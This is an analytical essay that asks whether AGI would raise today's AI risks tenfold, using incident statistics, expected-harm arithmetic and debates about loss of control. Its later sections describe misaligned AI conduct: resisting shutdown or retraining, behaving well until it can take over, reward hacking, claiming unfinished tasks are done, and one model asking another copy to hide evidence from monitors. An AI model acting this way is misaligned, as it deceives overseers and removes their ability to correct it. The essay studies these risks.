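# Would artificial general intelligence multiply the risks of today's AI tenfold?

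## The claim and what would have to be measured to check it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive work. There is no generally agreed definition, but several companies say they aim to build such a system. Many people believe that the harms AI does today are a small version of those AGI would do, and that AGI would raise the risk about tenfold.

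That belief contains three claims, and a person can accept one while rejecting the others. The weak form is that AGI would enlarge harms people already suffer from AI, such as fraud with cloned voices, biased decisions about loans or jobs, and false information. The strong form is that AGI would also cause new kinds of harm. The usual example is loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. The numerical form is that the risks would be about ten times as large. Serious people have argued for the weak and strong forms in print, but the tenfold figure has much less published support.

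### Who holds which form

Bengio, Hinton and 23 colleagues, including several other leading machine learning researchers, make both the weak and the strong form of the claim in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, which first circulated in October 2023 and appeared in *Science* in May 2024. They point to misinformation and algorithmic discrimination as harms already evident, and expect more advanced systems to amplify social injustice and erode social stability. Companies are also trying to build AI that pursues goals and acts in the world with little supervision. Bengio and his colleagues think this could create new risks, including an irreversible loss of human control and, at the extreme, human extinction. They ask governments to prepare for "the amplification of ongoing harms, as well as novel risks", but give no figure for either.

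Grey and Segerie (2025) take much the same position in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a textbook chapter from the French Center for AI Safety. They write that more capable systems "create larger–scale risks" and that the abilities that drive progress also create new categories of risk. For example, a system that writes better code might also write code to replicate itself. Their diagram shows risk rising with capability, but they note in the caption that the curves are illustrative and represent no specific forecast, so the diagram doesn't provide a multiplier.

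Some writers emphasize the strong form of the claim almost exclusively. Keep The Future Human's *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?* describes full AGI as "a fundamental shift in the nature of the world", comparable to adding a new and more capable species of intelligence to the planet. If that is right, extrapolating from today's chatbot failures is the wrong way to estimate AGI's risks.

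The Federation of American Scientists (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks*, reached a more gradual picture. With the Future of Life Institute, which also paid for the event, it held a roundtable in the US Capitol in September 2025 for about 80 people from government, national security, universities, industry and civil society. By the Federation's account they broadly agreed that more general and more autonomous systems could pose significant economic and security risks. The Federation concludes that these risks "do not hinge on" the arrival of one clearly defined milestone such as AGI, and that they emerge gradually as reasoning, autonomy and scale expand. This matters for the tenfold claim. If risk climbs along a slope, "the risk from AGI" is the height of the slope at a point somebody has chosen, and a different point gives a different multiplier. (The Federation's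 view is not purely gradual, though. It also writes of capability thresholds beyond which systems would have qualitatively new economic, military or strategic effects.)

In *AGI is not a milestone*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2025) deny that AGI would mark any discontinuity in AI's effects on the world. They distinguish capability, how well a system solves a task, from power, its ability to change its environment, and argue that people decide how much power a system gets. On this view, AGI has no fixed risk multiplier, because the same system would do more or less harm depending on where people deploy it and who oversees it. Their one exception is that AI systems that improve their own successors might bring some discontinuities, and they want early warning of that. In *The AGI Mythology*, the AI Now Institute objects to the whole discussion, arguing that the promise of imminent AGI skews debates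 about how AI is affecting society.

None of these works contains the factor of ten. Bengio and colleagues write that AI's impact may soon be "massively" amplified, but they don't give a number. A search elsewhere found no published derivation. Until someone publishes one, the figure is a loose way of saying "a great deal more" and shouldn't be treated as a measurement.

A tenfold increase may seem natural partly because the inputs to AI have grown at about that rate. Bengio and colleagues reported that investment in training the leading models was tripling every year, while AI chips became 1.4 times more cost-effective and training algorithms 2.5 times more efficient. Together, these increased the effective computing effort behind a leading model about 10.5 times a year. The paper doesn't support the assumption that harm rises in proportion to computing effort, which would imply a tenfold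 increase in risk every year, with or without AGI.

### What counts as AGI

The multiplier is the risk with AGI-level systems divided by the risk with today's AI, so it depends on how AGI is defined. The Federation's volume quotes Google DeepMind researchers who expected 100 AI experts to give "100 related but different definitions" of the term.

OpenAI alone has used two definitions of AGI. In 2018 it defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Its later wording is "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", and its chief executive, Sam Altman, has since called AGI "not a super useful term". A briefing paper in the Federation of American Scientists' volume sets more explicit requirements: skilled-human performance on the broad majority of economically valuable cognitive tasks, the ability to learn and generalise across domains,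 and the ability to conduct AI research. At the roundtable, one speaker described AGI as general cognitive labour that anybody can scale up by buying more computing power. Another defined it by its strategic effect, as a machine for deceiving governments and armies, and a third by its ability to speed up AI research.

Kapoor and Narayanan group definitions of artificial general intelligence by whether they are based on a system's impact on the world, its internal workings, or its behaviour in controlled tests. The tenfold claim depends to a surprising degree on which kind of definition is used.

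OpenAI's 2018 definition of AGI is one of the impact definitions. A system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work has to be doing that work, or at least be in a position to do it, in hospitals, banks, laboratories and ministries. Kapoor and Narayanan object that this describes the state of the world and cannot be tested in a laboratory. The definition also makes a large risk multiplier almost automatic, because it includes wide deployment, which brings wide exposure to failure.

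By contrast, a system could meet a definition of AGI based on tests while hardly anyone used it for anything important, and the harm it did might be small. The forecasting site Metaculus, for instance, has a question on human–machine parity that is decided by exam questions in mathematics, physics and computer science. By a loose enough standard, AGI has already arrived. The economist Tyler Cowen said in 2025 that if AGI is something you know when you see it, he had seen it in OpenAI's o3 model. By that standard, the multiplier compares the harm from o3 with the harm from the systems just before it, and recorded harm did not jump tenfold after o3.

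Under definitions based on internal workings, a system counts as artificial general intelligence if it understands causes, makes plans and reasons as people do. These definitions are the hardest to apply, because nobody can readily observe those properties. They are also the least useful for assessing harm, because a system can help somebody commit fraud without thinking like a person.

The plain definition, a system that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive work, is close to the wording Bengio and colleagues use for what companies are racing to build. It concerns ability only. How widely people deploy such a system, and under what supervision, then remains a separate quantity that somebody has to estimate, which is the more honest arrangement. (Forecasts of AGI's arrival rest on yet other definitions.)

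### A baseline that moves

Checking the claim means dividing the risk from AGI by a baseline, the risk from today's AI. The baseline depends on which systems are counted, at what date and with what safeguards. People who say "ten times the risk of today's AI" rarely give a date, and "today's AI" has changed a good deal since people began saying it.

Bengio and colleagues described the AI systems of their time as having limited autonomy. Their example of what was coming was GPT-4, which did not act on its own but which developers had quickly adapted to browse the web, use software tools, and design and run chemistry experiments. Two years later, the roundtable in the Capitol still described frontier systems as mostly tools that augment human labour, with some limited autonomous actions. Williams and Scurrell (2026) recount in *The Watchtower Imperative* that by the middle of 2026, frontier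 models had shown that they could autonomously find large numbers of zero-day vulnerabilities, which are software flaws that the software's makers do not yet know about.

Suppose some risk was 1 unit with the systems of 2023, is 4 units with those of late 2026, and would be 10 with AGI. The multiplier is 10 from the 2023 baseline and 2.5 from the 2026 one. Two people could therefore cite different multipliers while agreeing about the risk itself. A claim that was roughly right in 2023 can also become false later, because part of the predicted increase has already happened and is now included in the baseline.

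Safeguards also affect the baseline, because a model whose developer filters dangerous requests carries less risk than the same model without the filter. If developers improve their filters while AGI remains equally dangerous, the baseline falls and the multiplier rises, even though nobody is worse off. Comparing today's safeguarded systems with a future system that has no safeguards will therefore exaggerate how much capability adds to the risk. A fair comparison states which safeguards each system has.

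### Why the unit matters

Even with AGI defined and a baseline fixed, "ten times the risk" is meaningless without a measure of risk. The standard measure in risk analysis is expected harm, which is the probability of each outcome multiplied by its severity, summed over all outcomes.

> expected harm = (probability₁ × severity₁) + (probability₂ × severity₂) + …

An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. In the example, AI causes 100 incidents a year, each killing one person, and there is also a 0.1% chance each year of an AI catastrophe that kills a million. The ordinary incidents contribute 100 expected deaths a year and the catastrophe contributes 0.001 × 1,000,000, or 1,000, for a total of 1,100. Each case that follows supposes that AGI arrives and changes one thing.

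| Invented case | Deaths in ordinary incidents | Yearly chance of a million deaths | Expected deaths a year | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 100 | 0.1% | 1,100 | 1 |
| Chance of catastrophe rises tenfold | 100 | 1% | 10,100 | 9.2 |
| Ordinary incidents rise tenfold | 1,000 | 0.1% | 2,000 | 1.8 |
| Both rise tenfold | 1,000 | 1% | 11,000 | 10 |

In the second row, expected harm rises about ninefold but the number of ordinary incidents stays the same, so a newspaper reader would notice no difference in most years. In the third row, newspapers carry ten times as many stories of people killed by AI, but expected harm less than doubles. Someone who counts incidents would therefore call the third row "ten times riskier", while someone who computes expected deaths would say that of the second.

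The overall multiplier is an average of the separate multipliers, each weighted by its share of expected harm at the baseline. In the table, the catastrophe supplies 1,000 of the 1,100 expected deaths, or 91%, so its multiplier mostly determines the overall one. The result therefore depends heavily on the baseline chance of catastrophe, which nobody can observe. If we changed only that guess, from 0.1% to 0.01%, baseline harm would be 200 expected deaths, and a rise to the same 1% under AGI would give an overall multiplier of about 50.

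The strong form of the belief holds that AGI would bring harms that today's systems cannot cause. The baseline for such harms is zero, so their increase cannot be expressed as a multiple. It can be expressed as a difference, such as the number of additional expected deaths a year, but a multiplier only makes sense for harms that already exist to some degree. Anyone who holds both the strong form and the numerical form therefore needs to specify which harms would increase tenfold. Because a probability cannot exceed 100%, a person who already puts the probability of some catastrophe above 10% also cannot think that AGI will make it ten times as likely. Experts' estimates of the probability of catastrophe vary widely.

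Expected harm also has weaknesses. It treats 1,000 certain deaths as equal to a one-in-a-thousand chance of a million deaths, and many people would reject that, some because they think the certain deaths are worse and others because they think the gamble is. Grey and Segerie give one reason to pay extra attention to the worst outcomes: nobody could learn from an existential catastrophe and install better safeguards afterwards. They reserve "catastrophic" for harm that affects about 10% of the world's population, or some 800 million people, so the invented disaster above would fall far short of it. They also count people affected, which is a looser test than people killed. The chance of a million deaths could rise tenfold without the chance of anything worse rising by the same factor.

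The table counts only deaths, so the false arrests, savings lost to fraud and denied insurance claims that make up much of the existing record would score zero. These harms could be measured in money or in years of healthy life, but that would change the weights and therefore the multiplier again.

### What the incident records can supply

The number of ordinary incidents is the only quantity in the invented sum with a public record. The AI Incident Database, which opened in 2020, collects documented cases in which an AI system caused or nearly caused harm, and human editors review each submission. Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI) publishes the yearly totals in its annual survey of the field. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives 362 incidents for 2025 and 233 for 2024; the annual number was under 100 before 2022.

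The total for 2023 is less settled. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024) put it at 123, up 32.3% from 2022. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) described the 233 incidents of 2024 as a 56.4% increase, which implies 149 for 2023, the figure Williams and Scurrell use. The 2023 total therefore grew by about a fifth between the two reports. HAI notes that the database's editors keep updating past years. The increase for 2024 is 56% if measured from the revised 2023 total and 89% if measured from the original one.

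If the counts are taken at face value, recorded incidents rose from 149 in 2023 to 362 in 2025, a factor of about 2.4. The size of a tenfold increase therefore depends on the baseline year. Ten times the 2023 count would be 1,490 incidents a year, which is only about four times the 2025 count.

The choice of database matters more than the choice of edition. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that gathers incidents automatically from news in many languages. Stanford HAI reports that the monitor's monthly count peaked at 435 in January 2026, with a six-month average of 326. At that average rate, the monitor would log some 3,900 incidents in a year, nearly eleven times the AI Incident Database's total for 2025. Two reasonable ways of counting incidents therefore differ by about the same factor as the increase in risk that the claim attributes to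 AGI.

Some of the gap comes from definitions. In the preprint *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) merged the AI Incident Database, the OECD monitor and a third collection of AI incidents and controversies. They first checked whether each OECD report involved actual harm and whether an AI system had contributed to it, then combined duplicates. That left 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and early September 2026, 6,129 from the OECD monitor and 2,872 from the other two. Language models did the sorting, and the main model agreed closely with a human coder on a sample of 100 incidents.

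All of these records are incomplete. The AI Incident Database favors cases that were covered in English-language media or attracted attention. Allmendinger and colleagues point out that companies have no duty to report incidents publicly. Under the European Union's AI Act, providers of high-risk systems must tell the authorities about serious incidents, but need not tell the public. Among 1,901 incidents that the team could match to companies' filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, the companies themselves had reported fewer than 2%. The filings mention the relevant type of risk for 67% of incidents in which a system failed or came under attack, but for only 2% of those that damaged things like public information or democratic processes. Williams and Scurrell call the incident totals severe underestimates, citing commercial disincentives and high legal thresholds for reporting.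 They are probably right that the totals are too low, though they don't estimate how many incidents are missing.

Counting incidents also ignores their severity. The suicide of a fourteen-year-old who had come to depend on an AI companion, a $25 million transfer by an employee fooled by a deepfake video call, and a voice assistant's suggestion that a ten-year-old touch a coin to a live plug each count as one incident. Allmendinger and colleagues count a continuing episode, including later lawsuits, as one. Grey and Segerie put the number of people harmed by such individual and local failures at anywhere from thousands to hundreds of thousands, a range that spans a factor of about a hundred. With a baseline this uncertain, a real tenfold change in the number of people harmed could go undetected.

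The yearly count of incidents is the product of how much people use AI, how often a use leads to harm, and what share of the harm somebody records, so a change in any of the three could have contributed to the rise from 149 in 2023 to 362 in 2025. If use had tripled over that period, the 2.4-fold rise would mean about a fifth fewer recorded incidents per use. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it*, a trade-press account of the same figures, attributes the growth to the broader presence of AI systems in real settings. Better reporting may also have contributed, since journalists now watch for AI failures and the database has had years to become known.

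McKinsey and the AI Index surveyed organisations about their own experience, which gives a partial check that does not rely on the press. The share that reported any AI incident was 8% in both 2024 and 2025, but among those that had incidents, the share with three to five rose from 30% to 50%. Incidents seem to have become more frequent in organisations that already had them, without spreading to more organisations. Heavier use by the same firms or less reliable systems could explain this pattern, and the survey does not show which. It also leaves out China.

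Even a perfect count of past incidents would not measure the risk of the rare outcome that dominates the invented sum. If the yearly chance of catastrophe rose from 0.1% to 1%, the chance of seeing no catastrophe in ten years would fall only from about 99% to about 90%, so the incident log would probably look the same. Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* describes a resulting argument among researchers in which present harms are tangible, existential threats are theoretical, and it has become hard to tell which claims have a scientific basis. Evidence about the rare outcome has to come from other sources, chiefly tests of what AI systems can do and how they behave, and the judgement of people who study them.

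## Whether the risks of AGI are today's risks on a larger scale

The record of AI incidents would be a much better guide to AGI if the harms in it were small versions of the harms to come. Many people think they are. Few of them write the argument out in full, but its parts appear across a decade of work on AI safety and ethics, and together they run roughly like this:

1. Today's AI harms have identifiable causes: objectives that miss what designers meant, expertise made cheap for people with bad aims, power concentrated in few hands, and competition that rewards haste.
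2. These causes persist as AI systems improve.
3. The damage grows with what people trust the systems to do.
4. AGI would therefore bring the same harms, only larger.

Call this the argument from smaller versions. Its conclusion is the weak form of the claim, and it gives a direction but no factor.

The argument also depends on the rarely stated premise that a failure does more damage when the harm builds up faster or when people take longer to stop it.

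> harm from one failure = harm per week × weeks until somebody stops it

Suppose a faulty screening system wrongly refuses loans to 100 people a week, and the bank takes ten weeks to notice, which makes 1,000 wrongful refusals. If ten banks of the same size use the system and also take ten weeks to notice, the total is 10,000, a tenfold increase. If they take 100 weeks, it is 100,000. If nobody can ever stop the system, the total keeps growing. So a tenfold estimate for AGI holds only if people can correct it about as well as they can correct current AI, and most of the serious disagreement is about whether they could.

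### The case that the causes carry over

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) sorts machine learning accidents by where the design went wrong, using an office-cleaning robot as its main example. If the designer rewards the robot for seeing no mess, it may switch off its own vision. This is reward hacking, or scoring well in a way the designer did not intend. The robot may also knock over a vase because the designer did not think to include vases in the objective. Sometimes the designer knows what the robot should do but cannot check its work often enough. For example, the robot should throw away sweet wrappers and keep stray phones, but asking the owner about every item would take too much time. Learning can also go wrong, as when the robot experiments with a wet mop on an electrical socket or applies habits from the office on a factory floor.

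None of this requires superintelligence, and Amodei and colleagues deliberately left such scenarios aside. But they expected the same problems to matter more as AI systems grew more capable and took on more important functions in society. They thought autonomy in particular might amplify the problems. Speech software that only makes recommendations has limited potential for harm, whereas a system running an industrial process can do damage that people may be unable to correct. These points support the view that AGI's risks are today's risks on a larger scale, but another of their remarks counts against it. They thought an agent might have to be quite sophisticated before it could hack its reward in a dangerous way, which might explain why so few people had studied the problem. If so, the crude systems of the time could not have shown a small version of that danger.

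In a passage of his book *Human Compatible* that Murray reprints in *Algorithms That Change Us*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell describes a wrong objective already in use on a huge scale. Companies typically design the algorithms that choose what people see on social media to maximise the probability that a user clicks. Russell argues that changing users' preferences, so that their clicks become easier to predict, achieves this better than just learning what they like. People with extreme political views tend to be more predictable, so the algorithm could push users towards extremes without anyone intending it.

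There is some evidence for this mechanism. CITRIS, a University of California research centre, reports that a Berkeley team including Russell found that certain recommender systems steer users' preferences, beliefs and moods. The finding does not show how much any real platform has polarised its users.

Russell stresses that the algorithms in his example are not particularly intelligent and matter because they influence billions of people. Only about eight billion people are alive, so no successor can reach ten times as many. A tenfold increase in this kind of harm would have to come from systems that affect each person more, for instance by managing their money or medical care as well as their news. Kapoor and Narayanan's distinction between capability and power applies here, because people decide whether to hand those tasks over.

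The remaining causes lie more with people and institutions than with code. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) traces several routes from existing AI to existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. It uses the philosopher Toby Ord's idea of a risk factor, which is something that makes such a catastrophe more likely or weakens the response to it, even if it is not one itself. The usual example is a war between great powers.

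They argue that rivalry between states over AI could raise the chance of a nuclear first strike. Recommender systems that spread false information could weaken the response to a pandemic, since quarantine and vaccination depend on public trust. AI surveillance could make a lasting repressive regime more likely. None of these dangers requires AGI. If developers racing each other got used to cutting corners on safety, and were still doing so when somebody built AGI, the same habit would contribute to the risks of both today's AI and AGI.

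Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen offer this as a hypothesis. They diagram causes and effects without estimating their size, and they mostly leave out the ways AI could help against the same dangers, so it is unclear whether AI raises or lowers the risk overall. Their argument still matters for the multiplier because, if existing AI already adds to existential risk, the baseline for that harm is above zero, although nobody knows what it is.

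Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019) made a more general case in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, a two-page comment in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. Researchers working on privacy and bias had come to look like a separate community from those worried about superhuman AI. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh called this perceived disconnect a mistake because the two sets of issues are connected in many ways. They are surely right about the connections, but these don't show that the risks of AGI are today's risks on a larger scale, since two problems can share a cause and a regulator and still differ enormously in how much harm they can cause.

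### Sudden catastrophe and slow collapse

Geoffrey Hinton told CNN in 2023 that his concerns about existential risk were different from the ethical concerns of Timnit Gebru, a critic of bias in AI, and that he did not regard hers as "existentially serious". Kasirzadeh (2024) quotes the interview in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* as an example of separating existential concerns from ethical ones. She thinks this separation is unsound and comes from picturing only one kind of catastrophe.

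She calls that kind decisive, meaning that an abrupt, large-scale event kills everybody or ruins humanity's prospects beyond recovery. The stock example is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's paperclip maximiser, a superintelligent system whose only goal is to make paperclips. It gathers resources and prevents people from switching it off, because both steps help with almost any goal, and eventually turns everything into paperclips. In an accumulative catastrophe, smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a triggering event causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. Many different AI systems contribute, and none has to be superintelligent.

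Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a thought experiment set in 2040, which she calls the "perfect storm MISTER" after the harms it combines: manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and the erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. In it, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth. Then an AI-driven cyberattack blacks out power grids on three continents. Markets, already destabilised by AI-driven manipulation, collapse. Governments cannot restore order, partly because people no longer believe them after years of fabricated media, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. Most of these harms already exist in some form, including the discrimination and loss of privacy that people usually treat as ethical issues.

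The weak point is the last step, from collapse to permanent collapse. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have fallen before without humanity dying out. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and cites how COVID-19 spread from one region and disrupted economies everywhere. That is evidence that a shock can spread, but not that the world couldn't recover from one, and economies did recover. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that a catastrophe need not be existential if people survive and can rebuild, and that severe disruption is much easier to establish than a permanent end.

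Accumulative catastrophe consists of today's harms, enlarged and combined. Although that seems to make it the ideal case for the argument from smaller versions, it doesn't support a fixed multiplier, because the outcome depends on a threshold. Suppose a society can repair 100 serious disruptions a year. If AI raises the number of disruptions from 5 to 50, the society repairs them all. If AI raises it from 20 to 200, which is also a tenfold increase, 100 go unrepaired every year and the accumulating damage pushes the society towards collapse.

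*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) describes another slow scenario alongside Kasirzadeh's. AI systems replace people in the economy, culture and government until institutions no longer depend on people and so stop serving them. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that both scenarios contain only feedback that makes matters worse, and that people in them hardly resist, although conflict has accompanied past technological change. This objection weakens the premise that the causes persist, because people who expect harm may organise against it and remove the cause. It is only partly reassuring, because Jedlička thinks the most consequential disruption could come from the conflict itself, as people react to the expectation of very powerful AI before it arrives.

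Theorists of sudden catastrophe, for their part, leave out the other ways AI could cause one. Vredenburgh's *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle* uses Kasirzadeh's distinction to argue that a prominent model of how humanity might survive AI must be made more complex to include them.

### Four risks, and how far each resembles its small version

Whether a small harm is a good guide to a large one depends on whether the two have the same cause, and whether people can undo the damage and learn from small failures how to prevent big ones. The answers vary by risk.

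The argument that AGI's risks are larger versions of today's works best for discrimination and lost privacy. A hiring system that learned from biased decisions will reproduce the bias whether it screens a hundred applicants or a million. People can often reverse a biased decision, though they can't make leaked medical records secret again. Failures are frequent, and a regulator who has examined one unfair lending model knows what to look for in the next. For these risks, the tenfold claim could be literally true if institutions gave AI ten times as many decisions and its error rate stayed the same.

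Even so, scale can change the harm. If one bank's model wrongly rejects an applicant, that person can try another bank. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* notes that failures may become correlated if essential institutions depend on shared models. In that case, the other banks would wrongly reject the applicant too. Known problems can also go unfixed. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen cite research finding that even democracies with strong legal traditions often fail to protect individual rights in their surveillance programmes.

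Computer crime and biological weapons need to be treated as separate kinds of misuse. In both, a person with bad aims gets help that used to require an expert, but they differ in nearly everything else. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, an essay published in July 2026 on the blog *Windows on Theory* by a writer who works at OpenAI and Harvard, contrasts the two. Cyberattacks are common, so defenders get constant practice, and they can repair most of the damage. The writer expects AI to help defenders more than attackers in the end, because cheap programming lets companies fix old bugs without giving up new features, and AI agents could install patches for hospitals that cannot afford security staff. Attackers may adopt the tools sooner, however. In 2022, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen found the reasons to expect an advantage for attackers persuasive, though they acknowledged that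 the question was disputed.

Attacks with biological weapons are very rare, partly because an attacker also has to obtain materials, make the weapon and spread it without detection. As a result, there are almost no small failures to learn from, and deaths from an attack can't be reversed. The closest substitute is a natural pandemic, from which people can learn about early detection, fast vaccines and protective equipment, but little about how much an AI system would add to an attacker's chances. For this risk, a lack of incidents with today's AI is weak evidence about AGI in either direction.

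Wealth, surveillance and dependence on a few companies already concentrate power, but people can still push back to some extent. When Australia proposed in 2021 to make platforms pay for news, Facebook restricted Australian news outlets on its site and Google threatened to withdraw its search engine, but the parties eventually reached an agreement. AGI could remove one check on power, which is a government's need for people to carry out its orders. Officials told to persecute opponents today can leak, refuse or resign, and the *Windows on Theory* writer worries about AI systems that would do none of these. A state that no longer needed people's cooperation would pose a different kind of risk from today's lobbying, not just a larger one.

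Small abuses do teach people what to forbid, but those people may lose the power to act on the lesson, especially if, as the same writer fears, legislatures and courts adopt AI much more slowly than the executive. He thinks voters would not tolerate AI-driven mass impoverishment as long as democracy survives. Critics answered that governments already defy public opinion on issues where voters are fairly united, and that a company with early access to AGI could lobby far more effectively than any existing group. He conceded that leaders can get away with unpopular policies, but thought this would be much harder once voters feel the effects in their daily lives. Both replies seem right, so his argument depends mostly on whether democracy survives.

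Loss of control is the risk that most clearly develops from a present failure. The robot that hides the mess and the machine that turns the world into paperclips both pursue an objective that differs from what somebody meant. But the other two answers are worst for this risk, because the harm is irreversible by definition and the main dispute is whether small failures teach anything useful.

### When correction itself fails

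The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has studied AI alignment for two decades, makes the strongest case that AGI's risks would differ in kind from today's. Its researchers argue that companies want systems that can finish long, difficult projects. To do that, a system has to keep finding ways around obstacles. Being shut down or retrained towards a different goal would make it less likely to achieve almost any goal it had. A capable system that pursues its goals persistently would therefore treat correction as another obstacle, even if it had no malice or instinct for self-preservation.

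Developers of weak systems can train a model, find out what is wrong with it, and train it again, because the model can do little to resist. MIRI argues that modern AI development depends on this cycle of failure and repair. A system that had the wrong goals and could resist correction would end the cycle, because developers would get no further attempt after the first serious failure. MIRI's *AGI Ruin* contrasts this with ordinary science, which usually allows unlimited retries, and says people must succeed on the "first critical try". It claims that people are not on course to solve the problem in time, though it may be solvable in principle.

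MIRI argues that testing beforehand doesn't remove the difficulty. Tests have to be safe, and a safe test gives the system no real opportunity to take over, so it can't show what the system would do with one. It also wouldn't be hard for the system to find the strategy of behaving well until an opportunity appears. In the formula for harm, this means that the number of weeks until somebody stops the failure would jump from a few to infinity at some level of capability, and that nobody could measure the jump from experience below that level, however much they had.

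Critics of the argument accept that people must at some point trust a system under conditions they could not fully test, but say it doesn't follow that this trust will probably be misplaced. A machine built in America usually works in Australia, although nobody has tested it there. To show that failure is likely, MIRI would have to explain why this particular change of conditions should defeat the safety methods. The critics think the change would defeat them if the system were already acting against its developers, because it would then misbehave exactly when it could succeed. Otherwise, they see no special reason why methods that have worked well for years should fail once systems become capable enough to take over.

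A defender of MIRI's view replied with invented numbers. Suppose two dozen things change between the conditions in which people can survive a failure and those in which they cannot. If observers notice early signs of half the changes and foresee half of the rest, six surprises remain, and one might be enough to cause disaster. But this conclusion depends on how many changes there are and how many of them are fatal, and both are in dispute. If there were three changes, each with a 5% chance of being both overlooked and fatal, the overall chance of disaster would be about 14%, an appalling risk but far from near-certainty.

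The critics' other objection concerns speed. MIRI expects AI to pass quickly from human-level to far superhuman ability, as happened in the board game Go, where programs went within about a year from never winning a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one to the strongest. Critics call Go unusual and point out that chess programs took far longer. A few years with roughly human-level systems would let people study them and use them to work on safety. One critic judged that a three-year window would make an AI takeover about three times less likely. MIRI's side answered that even if AI develops over a decade, there will still be a day when it becomes able to cause a catastrophe. That is true, but people would know more by that day if AI had developed slowly.

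### Whether there would be warning signs

The *Windows on Theory* essay makes the most developed recent case for gradual change. It grants that current models can be dishonest, disobey instructions and hack their rewards, but observes that these failures are usually related to the task, a pattern it calls bounded misalignment. A model may satisfy the letter of a request and miss its spirit, or pursue the request so eagerly that it breaks rules the user obviously wanted it to keep. According to the essay, models generally do not pretend to do one task while secretly working on an unrelated goal of their own.

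If misalignment is bounded in this way, people can use AI to watch AI. Developers routinely have one copy of a model do the work and instruct another copy to report on it. This works because each copy basically does its own task, so they don't collude. Developers can then catch more failures by adding more monitors or using stronger ones. If the models shared a hidden goal, extra monitors would not help.

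He also thinks that if ability alone produced hidden goals, they should have shown up by now. An OpenAI model had recently refuted an 80-year-old conjecture in geometry, and even the summary of its reasoning ran to 125 pages, so it could evidently carry out long plans. He expects that, with enough monitoring throughout training, developers could see scheming emerge before models became good at hiding it. They would look for a model that pursued the same long-term goal whatever task it was given. He admits that he has not defined bounded misalignment precisely or proved that it is the normal kind, and that it could turn into something worse as capability grows.

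In the best of the published responses, the respondent disputes what counts as a warning, arguing that a failure can be closely related to the task and still be adversarial. A paperclip maximiser, for example, does exactly what somebody asked, but disempowers its makers because that helps it make paperclips. On this account, a system starts working against people when its goals differ even slightly from theirs, an opportunity arises, and no trained restraint, such as honesty, stops it. Today's models have short tasks and few opportunities worth taking. More powerful models that run for long periods would have more such opportunities, so the same small difference in goals could produce far worse behaviour without any new defect appearing first. The respondent thinks models already work against their users in minor ways, for instance when they claim to have finished a task, notice that they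 haven't, and make excuses.

Another reader pointed to incidents, reported by OpenAI and described by the evaluation organisation METR, in which a model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. The writer replied that somebody had detected the attempts, as monitoring should. His reply shows that the copies do not always collude, but not how often they succeed in concealing evidence, because the report would not include successful concealments.

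Gradual change can be dangerous too. The essay's writer and his main critic both find a gradual scenario more realistic than a sudden one. In *AI 2027*, the scenario they discuss, each generation of AI helps to build and align the next, and the systems become steadily less trustworthy. The writer thinks this is unlikely and expects visible warnings, while the critic thinks it is basically what is happening. Warnings help only if somebody acts on them, and a company racing its competitors has a reason to fix the symptom and continue.

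MIRI is therefore right that no record of corrected failures, however long, directly shows what would happen with a system that can refuse correction. But its argument does not establish that such a system would refuse, which depends on the system's goals. The gradualist reply is sound for systems that cannot yet escape correction and whose monitors still report accurately. With those systems, developers can learn a great deal from small failures and check whether their methods keep working as models improve. Once either condition fails, past success is evidence only if the more capable systems resemble the earlier ones in the respects that matter. The strength of that evidence depends partly on whether the ability to do serious harm rises along with general capability and whether more capable models misbehave more or less often, both of which researchers can measure now.

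## Whether the ability to cause harm grows with general capability

A model that can find a flaw in a company's software for its engineers can find the same flaw for a thief. We would therefore expect the ability to cause harm to rise with general capability, and most available tests suggest that it does. The tenfold claim depends on the shape of this rise as much as on its direction.

In the simplest case, the ability to cause harm grows steadily with general capability, so measurements of a few generations of models can be extrapolated to the next. Alternatively, there may be a threshold, so that models are almost useless for some harmful task until they reach a certain level, and very useful soon afterwards. In that case, the absence of harm from today's models is weak evidence that their successors will be safe. Growth may also level off once something other than the model's ability,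 such as scarce materials or people's attention, becomes the limit. Steady growth could well multiply a risk by ten between today's AI and AGI. A threshold between the two could multiply it by far more, and if growth had already levelled off, the risk would stay about the same.

To tell these shapes apart, researchers need to give the same test to several models of different capability, and the test must be neither too hard nor too easy. Real improvement is invisible if every model fails, and growth seems to have levelled off if every model passes, even when harder questions would show that it hasn't. Researchers also need to record partial progress. A serious attack usually requires many steps to go right, so counting only completed attacks can make steady improvement look sudden. Suppose an attack has 32 steps, a model has the same chance of succeeding at each, and one failure ends the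 attempt.

| Chance of success at each step | Chance of completing all 32 |
|---|---|
| 80% | 0.08% |
| 90% | 3.4% |
| 95% | 19% |
| 98% | 52% |
| 99% | 72% |

Raising the success rate at each step by a tenth, from 90% to 99%, makes a completed attack 21 times as likely. Real attackers can retry a failed step, which would make the rise less abrupt.

### Simulated cyberattacks

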